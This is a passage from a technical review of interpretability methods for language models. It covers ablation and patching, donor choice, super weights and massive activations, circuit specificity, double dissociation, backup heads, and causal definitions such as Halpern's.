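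Khemais measured the resulting error in the margin for 39 ablations in five small networks. The larger the error, the less often the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers correctly (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, a threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed when Khemais applied it to all 39. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), examined the 18 ablations that involved more than one layer. The median error was 0.31 logits from interactions within layers and 0.59 from interactions across layers. The median total was only 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled. The theory does not bound the error from interactions across layers. The networks were also tiny and trained on artificial tasks, and Khemais describes the result of the companion paper's test on a real pretrained model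 as mixed.

Interactions affect swaps too. In the additive example, a swap has the same size of effect in either direction. Copying a carrier's output from A into B raises the margin by 4, and copying it from B into A lowers the margin by 4. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the two directions can give very different results in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sentences from the indirect object task, each paired with a donor sentence with three unrelated names. They either restored a head's original output in the donor run or replaced its output in the original run with the donor's. In both columns below, a positive number means the head's original output favours the right name.

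| Head | Role | Rise in logit difference from restoring | Fall in logit difference from replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | steers the name movers | −0.021 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 |

Of the model's 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks 1st by restoring and 12th by replacing, while head 8.6 ranks 133rd by restoring and 1st by replacing. Head 9.6 appears harmful under one method and helpful under the other.

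The difference for heads 8.6 and 5.5 arises because "John" does not occur in the donor sentence, so steering the name movers cannot make them copy it. Restoring a name mover's output raises the logit for "John" because that output already favours the name. Restoring is therefore good at finding components that hold an almost finished answer, while replacing is better at finding components that help to select it. Restoring a component that merely copies the answer would have an especially large effect.

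Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the effect of replacing minus the effect of restoring, which is −2.281 for head 9.9. They also prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in the rest of the stream) × (maximum curvature)

Each change is the length of the difference between the vectors on the two inputs. The curvature describes how far the later computation departs from a straight line. The interaction is zero if any of the three factors is zero.

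If a standing condition writes exactly the same vector on two inputs, swapping its output between them has no effect in either direction, however nonlinear the rest of the network is. This null result doesn't depend on the additivity assumption, though the assumption matters for the size of a carrier's effect. It is less safe to infer from a null result that the vectors were the same, because later components can also be unaffected by a difference or compensate for it.

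Judging swaps by how well they work in artificial networks would also be risky, because a method can perform well on these networks and be less reliable in trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers built with Tracr, a tool that translates a written program into network weights, and found that every interaction was practically zero in 99 of them. Tracr gives each variable its own space in the residual stream, so signals usually combine by simple addition.

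### The choice of donor

A component may be constant across one set of inputs and informative across another, so whether it looks like a standing condition depends on which donor inputs are used. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses this dependence to identify what one route through a small transformer carries. The task's inputs included three quantities, D, N and B. Replacing what the route delivered to the output position with what it delivered on a donor input moved the answer towards the donor's when the donor differed in D, but not when it differed only in N or B. If all the donors had differed only in N or B, the route would have looked irrelevant or like a standing condition.

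Very similar donors keep interactions small, but they can also hide parts of the mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by restoring and by replacing them, then compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.919 when the donor sentence exchanged the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. The higher correlation favors exchanging the names, but that design would have excluded head 5.5 and three related heads from the 26 highest-ranked heads, whereas replacement with the unrelated names ranked head 5.5 second. After an exchange, the repeated name is still in the same position in the sentence. A head that signals this position therefore writes much the same vector as before, so swapping its output has little effect, as with the offset in the invented model.

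Very different donors create another problem, because they may disrupt the computation without transferring anything useful. Guo and colleagues selected donors by how confidently the model answered them and by how much each layer contributed, and then compared them with other donors:

| Replacement | Swap index, first MLP block | Swap index, attention heads of layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.181 | 0.044 |
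| Random donor from the same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Donor from the indirect object task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |

For the MLP block, activations from a sentence about Mary and John did as much damage as those from a prompt about another fact, and random noise did more than half as much. For the attention heads, noise did three-quarters as much damage as activations from a matched donor. Since real activations have a larger effect than noise, some of the damage seems to come from their content. But a large swap index alone does not show that the component transferred a particular fact, because the index squares every change and discards its direction.

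Checking whether the output moves to the donor's answer is more informative. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how language models follow conditional rules, records a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep a probability of at least 0.30 after the swap, so a swap that merely scatters probability over unrelated words does not count. The same check would help with the apple sentences. If a head carries the choice of name, copying its output from the sentence about Mary should make "Mary" likely, whereas a swap that only disrupts the model may make both names unlikely.

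## Components that many tasks depend on

The argument's third premise is that the information lost in an ablation is used specifically for the behaviour under study. This is false if other tasks also depend on the component, and testing a single task cannot show whether they do.

### Super weights and massive activations

In the most extreme cases, the component is a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, ruins the model. They called this weight, which is in an early MLP block, a super weight. They measured the model's average accuracy on seven tasks and its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

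| Weights set to zero in Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| The super weight, with its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the weight lowered accuracy on all seven tasks. On one, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. A researcher who ran only that task might have missed the wider damage and concluded that the weight holds the ability to finish passages. Without the weight, the model tends to predict common words such as "the" whatever the text is about. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

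The super weight multiplies the output of one neuron and adds the result to one coordinate of the residual stream, where it produces an enormous value. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such values, which they called massive activations, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B the largest averages about 2,557, whereas a typical activation is about 0.2. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two coordinates. Zeroing four of them lowered average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, but zeroing four ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%.

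The two papers seem to describe the same path through the model. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates with massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that this neuron responds strongly to the first token of a text and hardly at all to later ones.

Nearly everything the model does depends on massive activations, but their average value works as well as the real one, so they act as a fixed condition. Later attention heads place much of their attention on the tokens that have them, a pattern known as an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), what the heads take from these tokens is nearly the same at every position and for every input, so it acts as a constant added to their output. The super weight may do more than produce the massive activation. When Yu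 and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also acts at other positions, where its effect need not be constant.

A model can apparently do without massive activations if it never learns to depend on them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. With the usual design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8, and a further variant reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. The paper describes massive activations as "implicit parameters" because they hardly vary. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) instead proposes that massive activations stabilise training by absorbing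 some of the training signal that reaches heavily attended tokens. If so, their historical function would be to stabilise training, although the finished model also depends on them.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the effect of even this ablation looks moderate by one measure. They found no effect in five other models, where they chose which weights to ablate by size. This is weak evidence that those models have no super weights, because the super weight in Llama-7B is not its largest weight.

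The same paper shows that a weight's importance under ablation is a poor guide to where a model can learn a task. Training only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions lowered accuracy from about 61% to 26%, close to guessing, while training 4,096 random weights in the MLP blocks' output matrices raised it to 64%. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reports that a small trained patch recovered about 93% of the performance the same model lost when a super weight was removed. The patch did not relearn the original weight, so the model seems to depend on what the weight supplied, but not necessarily on the weight itself.

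### Matched random controls and specificity

Removing a large enough part of any model will damage it. A researcher can allow for this with a matched random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same type. If the chosen parts do more damage than the random ones, they matter more to the task than most parts do. But a super weight would pass this test on every task. To find out whether the parts matter more to this task than to others, the researcher has to test specificity by also comparing the damage across tasks.

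Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran both tests. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task they looked for a circuit, meaning a set of parts responsible for the behaviour, as follows:

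1. They scored every part on each of 1,000 examples, using gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in its activation from a slightly altered prompt.
2. They kept the top 10% of parts for each example.
3. They put a part in the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.
4. They set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which compute the gradients differently. The two tests have simple formulas:

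necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = (drop on a task from ablating its own circuit) − (average drop on that task from ablating the other five circuits)

For example, if addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and 59 points on average without another task's circuit, the gap is 1 point. The averages over models and tasks were:

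| Parts | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The first row shows why a random control is not enough. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks hurt the task far more than ablating a random set did, but hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The gap between the two circuits was also small (1.6 points) with mean ablation.

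The main reason is that the circuits share many of their parts, especially MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. The problem is greater in the Gemma models, where a typical EAP-IG circuit contains about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks. Ablating that many would presumably ruin any task, and too few blocks remain to form a random control of the same type. But the result also holds in the two Llama models, where heads make up at least half of each EAP-IG circuit and the average gaps are −0.6 and 0.2 points. The 5.4-point gap under RelP, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points, compared with between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other models.

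A small gap could also mean that both ablations reduced accuracy as far as it could fall. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. The components for addition were specific to it: ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, ablating its components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The scoring method may have wrongly included some of these components in the circuits.

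Neuron circuits are much more specific than circuits of heads and blocks, but they hardly recur from one example to the next. Under EAP-IG, a task's neuron circuit covers a median of 3.9% of the top neurons for a given example, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

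Low recurrence may not always be a defect. On the indirect object task, a feature that favours "John" should matter only when "John" is the answer. Li and Subramani found something like this when they repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the 256 features that recurred across sentences, but ablating the top 10% of features for each sentence separately cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion because the separate sets were larger, with roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features each.

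### Evidence for specialised parts

Larger models also show specificity at the level of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. They then tested the model on a different task while setting these neurons to the values they would have had on an altered version of the problem.

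| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Much of the overall drop of 25.9% comes from formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. The separation is weaker for social reasoning, though still fourfold.

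These figures are evidence of specialisation by domain rather than by task, because the 25.9% is the damage to other tasks in the same domain when one task's neurons are ablated. If a researcher had found the neurons using subtraction and compared only subtraction with grammar, the neurons would have looked specific to subtraction, although many of them probably serve addition or logic too. The 186 transistors that each stopped only one of three games raised the same problem. A component is specific only relative to the tasks in the comparison, so the most informative tasks to include are those most similar to the target task.

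The results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, who also found that neurons were specific. Neither experiment shows whether whole heads and MLP blocks become more specific in models with tens of billions of parameters.

Bair and colleagues pose the stronger challenge because they found specificity in whole heads. Removing five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 40 points on school mathematics problems but by only 1 point on general benchmarks. Across the six models they tested, the losses were between 22.8 and 60.5 points on mathematics and at most 1.3 on general benchmarks. They found the heads by ablating many random subsets and fitting a regression to estimate each head's contribution to the damage.

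Part of this specificity comes from selection. The search also returned what Bair and colleagues call universal heads, which they filtered out because they affected several tasks. One of these in Llama-3.1-8B, head 1.29, did more damage to mathematics than the five specialised heads together:

| Ablated in Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Code | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.31 | −5.8 points | −47.0 points | −13.2 points |
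| Head 1.29 | −81.3 points | −63.4 points | −37.9 points |
| Head 1.31 | −81.2 points | −40.9 points | −25.8 points |

Without head 1.29, the model answered every programming problem in one benchmark with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime. Ranking heads only by their effect on mathematics would have put this one near the top. But the filter removed only a few heads per model and could not have created the large effect of the heads that remained. Ablating just two of those, heads 15.13 and 16.21, causes a loss of about 35 points.

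Bair and colleagues therefore disagree with Li and Subramani less than it appears. Li and Subramani ablated circuits containing many MLP blocks and any general-purpose heads that scored highly, while Bair and colleagues ablated five heads after removing the general-purpose ones. Both found components specialised for arithmetic, but Li and Subramani found none for the other five tasks. Arithmetic may be unusual in having specialised components, although Bair and colleagues also report heads specialised for code, swearing and rhyme.

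### Double dissociation

A large drop on one task and a small drop on another is called a dissociation. It doesn't by itself show that the ablated parts are specialised, because one task may be easier to disrupt. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a problem right from 98% to 90%. Accuracy falls by 8 points on one-step questions but from about 82% to 35% on ten-step problems, so equal damage to every step can look like a specific loss of mathematics. This can't fully explain the results for the five heads of Bair and colleagues, since ablating them hurt plain arithmetic even more than the longer mathematics problems.

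Neuropsychologists guard against this by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion mainly harms task A and another mainly harms task B. The advantage can be proved in a few lines. Suppose that both tasks depend on a single resource, of which a lesion leaves an amount r, and that having more of it never lowers accuracy:

accuracy on A = f(r)

accuracy on B = g(r)

If accuracy on A is lower after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, but accuracy on B is higher, the tasks must depend on at least two things that the lesions affect differently. If both relied on a single resource, lesion 1 would have to leave both less and more of it than lesion 2. A single effect, however large, cannot show that the tasks depend on different things.

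Han and colleagues come close to a double dissociation. Ablating their language neurons impaired language tasks but hardly affected reasoning, while ablating their formal reasoning neurons did the reverse. The models' written answers showed a similar contrast. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, while without the physical reasoning neurons, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

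The main objection is that a network can produce a double dissociation without having a separate module for each task. The psychologist David Plaut made this argument in 1995 in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, using a small network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", and others show the opposite pattern. Plaut's network showed both patterns after different lesions, although it had no part dedicated to either kind of word. Both kinds used the same two sets of connections, one that produced a rough first estimate of a word's meaning and one that cleaned it up. Abstract words depended more on the first set, while concrete words depended more on the second because they had more features of meaning in the model. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size and location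 had different effects depending on which connections they removed, so a researcher who studied single cases could find a dissociation by chance.

The universal heads may be an example in a language model. Ablating head 0.31 lowers the code score more than ablating head 1.31 does (47.0 against 40.9 points), but lowers the mathematics score far less (5.8 against 81.2). A single resource could not produce this pattern, but it would be wrong to call the heads a code module and a mathematics module, because ablating either one also lowers scores on general benchmarks. The difference on code is small and might be noise.

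Plaut's objection limits the conclusion but does not overturn it. The proof still rules out a single common resource, and Han and colleagues averaged over 2,070 pairs of tasks and six models, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a double dissociation does not show how the two sets of parts divide the work. They might perform separate computations, or two steps that every task uses to different degrees. Specificity also does not rule out a standing condition, because a fixed vector that only arithmetic heads need would look specific to arithmetic.

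### Shared components that do real work

A component that fails a specificity test may still be a working part, like the unit that adds numbers for both bills and dates. Li and Subramani themselves raise this possibility. Training may favour operations that a model can reuse, such as retrieving an item from the text or linking a name to a property, and this reuse might help the model handle unfamiliar problems.

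Earlier research interpreted shared components this way. As Li and Subramani recount, Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification were also used in a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the text, so a common procedure is plausible. But Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between addition and science questions, where one is much less plausible. We cannot tell from overlap alone whether tasks share a procedure or just depend on something that every task needs.

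Their case study contains probable examples of both. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further, and three were attention heads. Head 4.10 places 76% of its attention on the marker that begins the text, whatever the task, so it is probably an attention sink. Head 15.18 attends mostly to the body of the prompt, and its target varies by task. It places 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the truth values in logic problems, and 47% on the names in the indirect object task.

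Ablating the two heads on six tasks would put them in the same category, but they seem to do very different things. Head 15.18 looks like a general retrieval head, which would make it a working part of each task. However, where a head attends is only weak evidence of what it contributes. Swapping each head's output between sentences with different names would help to tell the two heads apart.

An ablation that also damages other tasks therefore hasn't identified a task-specific role, but the component may still have a role in the task. Calling head 15.18 a name head would be a mistake, but it could still help choose the name through an operation that the model also applies to digits and truth values.

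## Backup components and what they hide

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the model still predicted the right name almost as well, and the average logit difference fell by only 5%. They ran this test because each type of head in their circuit seemed to have several copies, and they wanted to see whether they had missed any.

The fourth premise of the argument is that the rest of the network works as it did before, except that it lacks the information. That premise is false in this case because other heads began to write the missing name. A component can therefore do a large share of the work and still have a small effect under ablation, which is the opposite of the consequences in earlier sections.

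### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and searched again for heads that directly affect the logits. They called the eight heads with the largest influence backup name movers. In the intact model, these heads behave in different ways. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one copies the repeated name from its first occurrence, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

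Gong, Lu and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference before and after the removal. Their prompts all follow one template, and the intact model's logit difference on them averages 2.57.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
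| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up to the total because MLP blocks and the embedding also contribute. The name movers' direct contribution nearly equals the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers the difference by only 0.28. The eight backups compensate for 1.11 of the loss. The other heads compensate for slightly more, 1.17, some of it perhaps because heads that push against the right name push less hard. The known backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation, even in the best-studied case.

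A circuit that leaves out the backups can still look excellent. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced circuit without them, and its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit of 26 heads. To expose such gaps they added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model:

incompleteness = |LD(circuit without K) − LD(model without K)|

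If the name movers are removed from both, the full model keeps working but the reduced circuit fails. The 26-head circuit matched the full model well when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. However, a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model can evidently use components that even this circuit omits.

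### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They ablated one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much every layer directly added to the logit of the intact model's top prediction.

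They found that, for most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed.

If d is the ablated layer's direct contribution and c is the combined change in what later layers contribute, then, with the final normalisation held fixed:

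change in logit = −d + c

Without compensation, c is zero. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, c was about 70% of d. Ablating a layer that contributed 2.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

The response of later layers also closely tracked the lost contribution from prompt to prompt. For the attention heads of layer 23 (of 32), the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the lost contribution it restored. At that depth, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks that had been lowering the top prediction's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Attention heads that take over from other heads were more prominent at earlier layers.

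Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, which would train a model to cope with missing parts. DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model without dropout or any similar technique, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2 small. Compensation also occurs in other models. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed it in many later layers of models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B.

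### The bias of single ablations

Compensation reduces some effects more than others, because some components have substitutes and others do not. It can therefore change the ranking of components as well as the size of their effects. Suppose parts P and Q each identify the correct name, and a shared stage, R, carries the result to the output. R can do this with the result from either one alone.

| Ablated | Logit difference | Effect |
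|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | |
| P | 4.0 | 0 |
| Q | 4.0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | −4.0 |
| P and Q | 0 | −4.0 |

Removing P or Q alone has no effect, but removing R destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ranked components by single ablations would put R first and place P and Q level with components that have nothing to do with names. This ranking puts the bottleneck above the mechanism, because P and Q select the name and R only passes on their output.

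Partial compensation can also reverse a ranking. If a working part contributes 3.0 and later components restore 70% of the loss, ablating it has a measured effect of 0.9. A bottleneck that contributes 1.0 and has no substitute would rank above it.

In GPT-2 small, the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are a rough counterpart to R. When Gong and colleagues ablated these heads, the logit difference fell by 1.31, more than four times the effect of ablating the name movers. This is probably because the backups need steering too. The steering heads are more than bottlenecks, since their output depends on the sentence. But they are partly relays, because much of that output is a signal about the position of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues traced to earlier heads. Single ablations are therefore biased towards components without substitutes, which may be bottlenecks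 or working parts.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that single ablations may not miss components at random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds. Mueller is responding to the view that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search.

### Preemption and overdetermination

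Philosophers of causation have studied the same problem for decades. An ablation applies what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, each is enough to break the bottle, so neither passes the test (overdetermination). If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle but fails the test, because Billy's would have broken it a moment later (preemption).

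In the invented model, the answer is overdetermined if P and Q both write it on every sentence, whereas P preempts Q if Q writes it only when P has not. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and adds that simple ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. That seems right only if the backup does not fully compensate for the ablation. If it does, ablating the first cause leaves the output unchanged, and the researcher finds neither component.

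True overdetermination may be rarer. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. Wang and colleagues also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, although parts with different roles might be redundant on one narrow task. Mueller's example is a pair of neurons, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms. Both might help predict the name of a country, and on a narrow set of questions they could look interchangeable.

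Contributions that add up can still become redundant if a later component saturates. Suppose a neuron's output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is −5 plus 10 for each of two signals. With both signals the output is almost exactly 1, with one it is 0.993, and with neither it is 0.007. Removing either signal alone changes the output by less than 1%, and a researcher who keeps only components whose removal has an effect above some threshold would discard both.

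Joseph Halpern's account of actual causation offers a way to repair the but-for test. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines it, the fact that X has value x is a cause of an outcome if:

1. X does have value x, and the outcome does occur;
2. for some set of other variables, if we freeze them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome no longer occurs; and
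3. X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's never hits it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever facts we hold fixed, removing it makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks.

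Researchers can use the same procedure in a transformer, and measuring the direct effect is one version of it, in which they freeze every other component. By this standard, the name movers cause GPT-2 small's answer, since they directly contribute 2.52 of the 2.57. A fully dormant backup would be like Billy, but the eight known backups are a mixed case because they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

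Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze only the eight backup heads, holding their outputs at the final position to their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response supports the answer. The fall is smaller than the 1.11 the backups had added, presumably because other components also compensated.

Halpern's definition treats overdetermination differently. If the rocks arrive together and we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock hits the bottle, the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw. Neither throw alone is a cause, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. The equivalent experiment for P and Q is to ablate both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a later approach by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set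 that is sufficient for the outcome. By this standard P is a cause on its own, because P and R together are enough for the right answer and R alone is not.

Researchers do not agree on which definition is correct. Halpern doubts that anyone could prove a definition right and aims only to show that one is useful. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that any such theory should respect.

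These refinements only add causes, which is the more serious limitation for distinguishing mechanisms from bottlenecks. They can identify working parts that single ablations miss, but they don't rule out the bottlenecks that single ablations find. Halpern proves that whatever passes the but-for test is also a cause under the new definition, so R remains a cause, and so does any constant vector that the computation needs.

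### Working parts without a backup

Single ablations can also miss a working component that has no backup. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a component may strongly affect another component that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

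Mueller found a case in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had identified a feature in one of its attention layers that helps to continue numbered lists, but no earlier component in their circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's output. This search found features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These features explain how the model recognises a numbered list, but the search based on the model's output had missed them.

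Choosing a nearer outcome also brings in components of doubtful relevance. Mueller's search returned features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts.

### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating components in combination can expose redundancy, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests searching step by step and running the reverse experiment, which activates a component on an input where it is normally inactive. In the invented model, switching on P alone would produce the answer, so this experiment would detect P even though ablation does not.

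Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search for the case where a researcher already knows the main components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, works as follows:

1. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and record the effect.
2. Remove the main set, such as the three name movers.
3. Ablate each remaining head again and record its effect in the damaged model.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

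If the researcher removes P, the effect of ablating Q grows from 0 to 4.0. The effect of ablating R is 4.0 with or without P, so its growth is zero. Subtracting the effect measured with P from the effect measured without it filters out components that were important all along, including bottlenecks.

To measure the size of an effect, Gong and colleagues take the change v(i) in the logit of each token i and compute

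size = sum over tokens of p(i) × (v(i) − m)²

where p(i) is the token's probability in the intact model and m is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. They then average over prompts. A shift that raises all logits equally counts as zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They also prove that no score based only on separate measurements of each component in the intact model can always find backups. The proof uses an answer signal of strength

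q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the main set is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is 1 unless the researcher ablates the backup. While q is 1, the backup's term is zero. Ablating it has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly, so gradients cannot detect it either. An irrelevant component with the same activation gives exactly the same measurements. Once q is 0, the whole signal depends on b.

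Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking of heads by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
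| Growth between the two effects | 0.941 |

The second figure comes from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives 0.815 for the same method, which would still leave growth well ahead. Growth scored between 0.961 and 0.974 with mean, resample or noise ablation, so the result is not specific to zero ablation. The choice of heads does matter, because the score fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth.

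Ablating the groups together confirmed that the backups matter:

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone reduces the logit difference only slightly, but ablating both reduces it by almost twice the sum of the separate effects. Even then, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model gives the correct name the higher logit 71% of the time.

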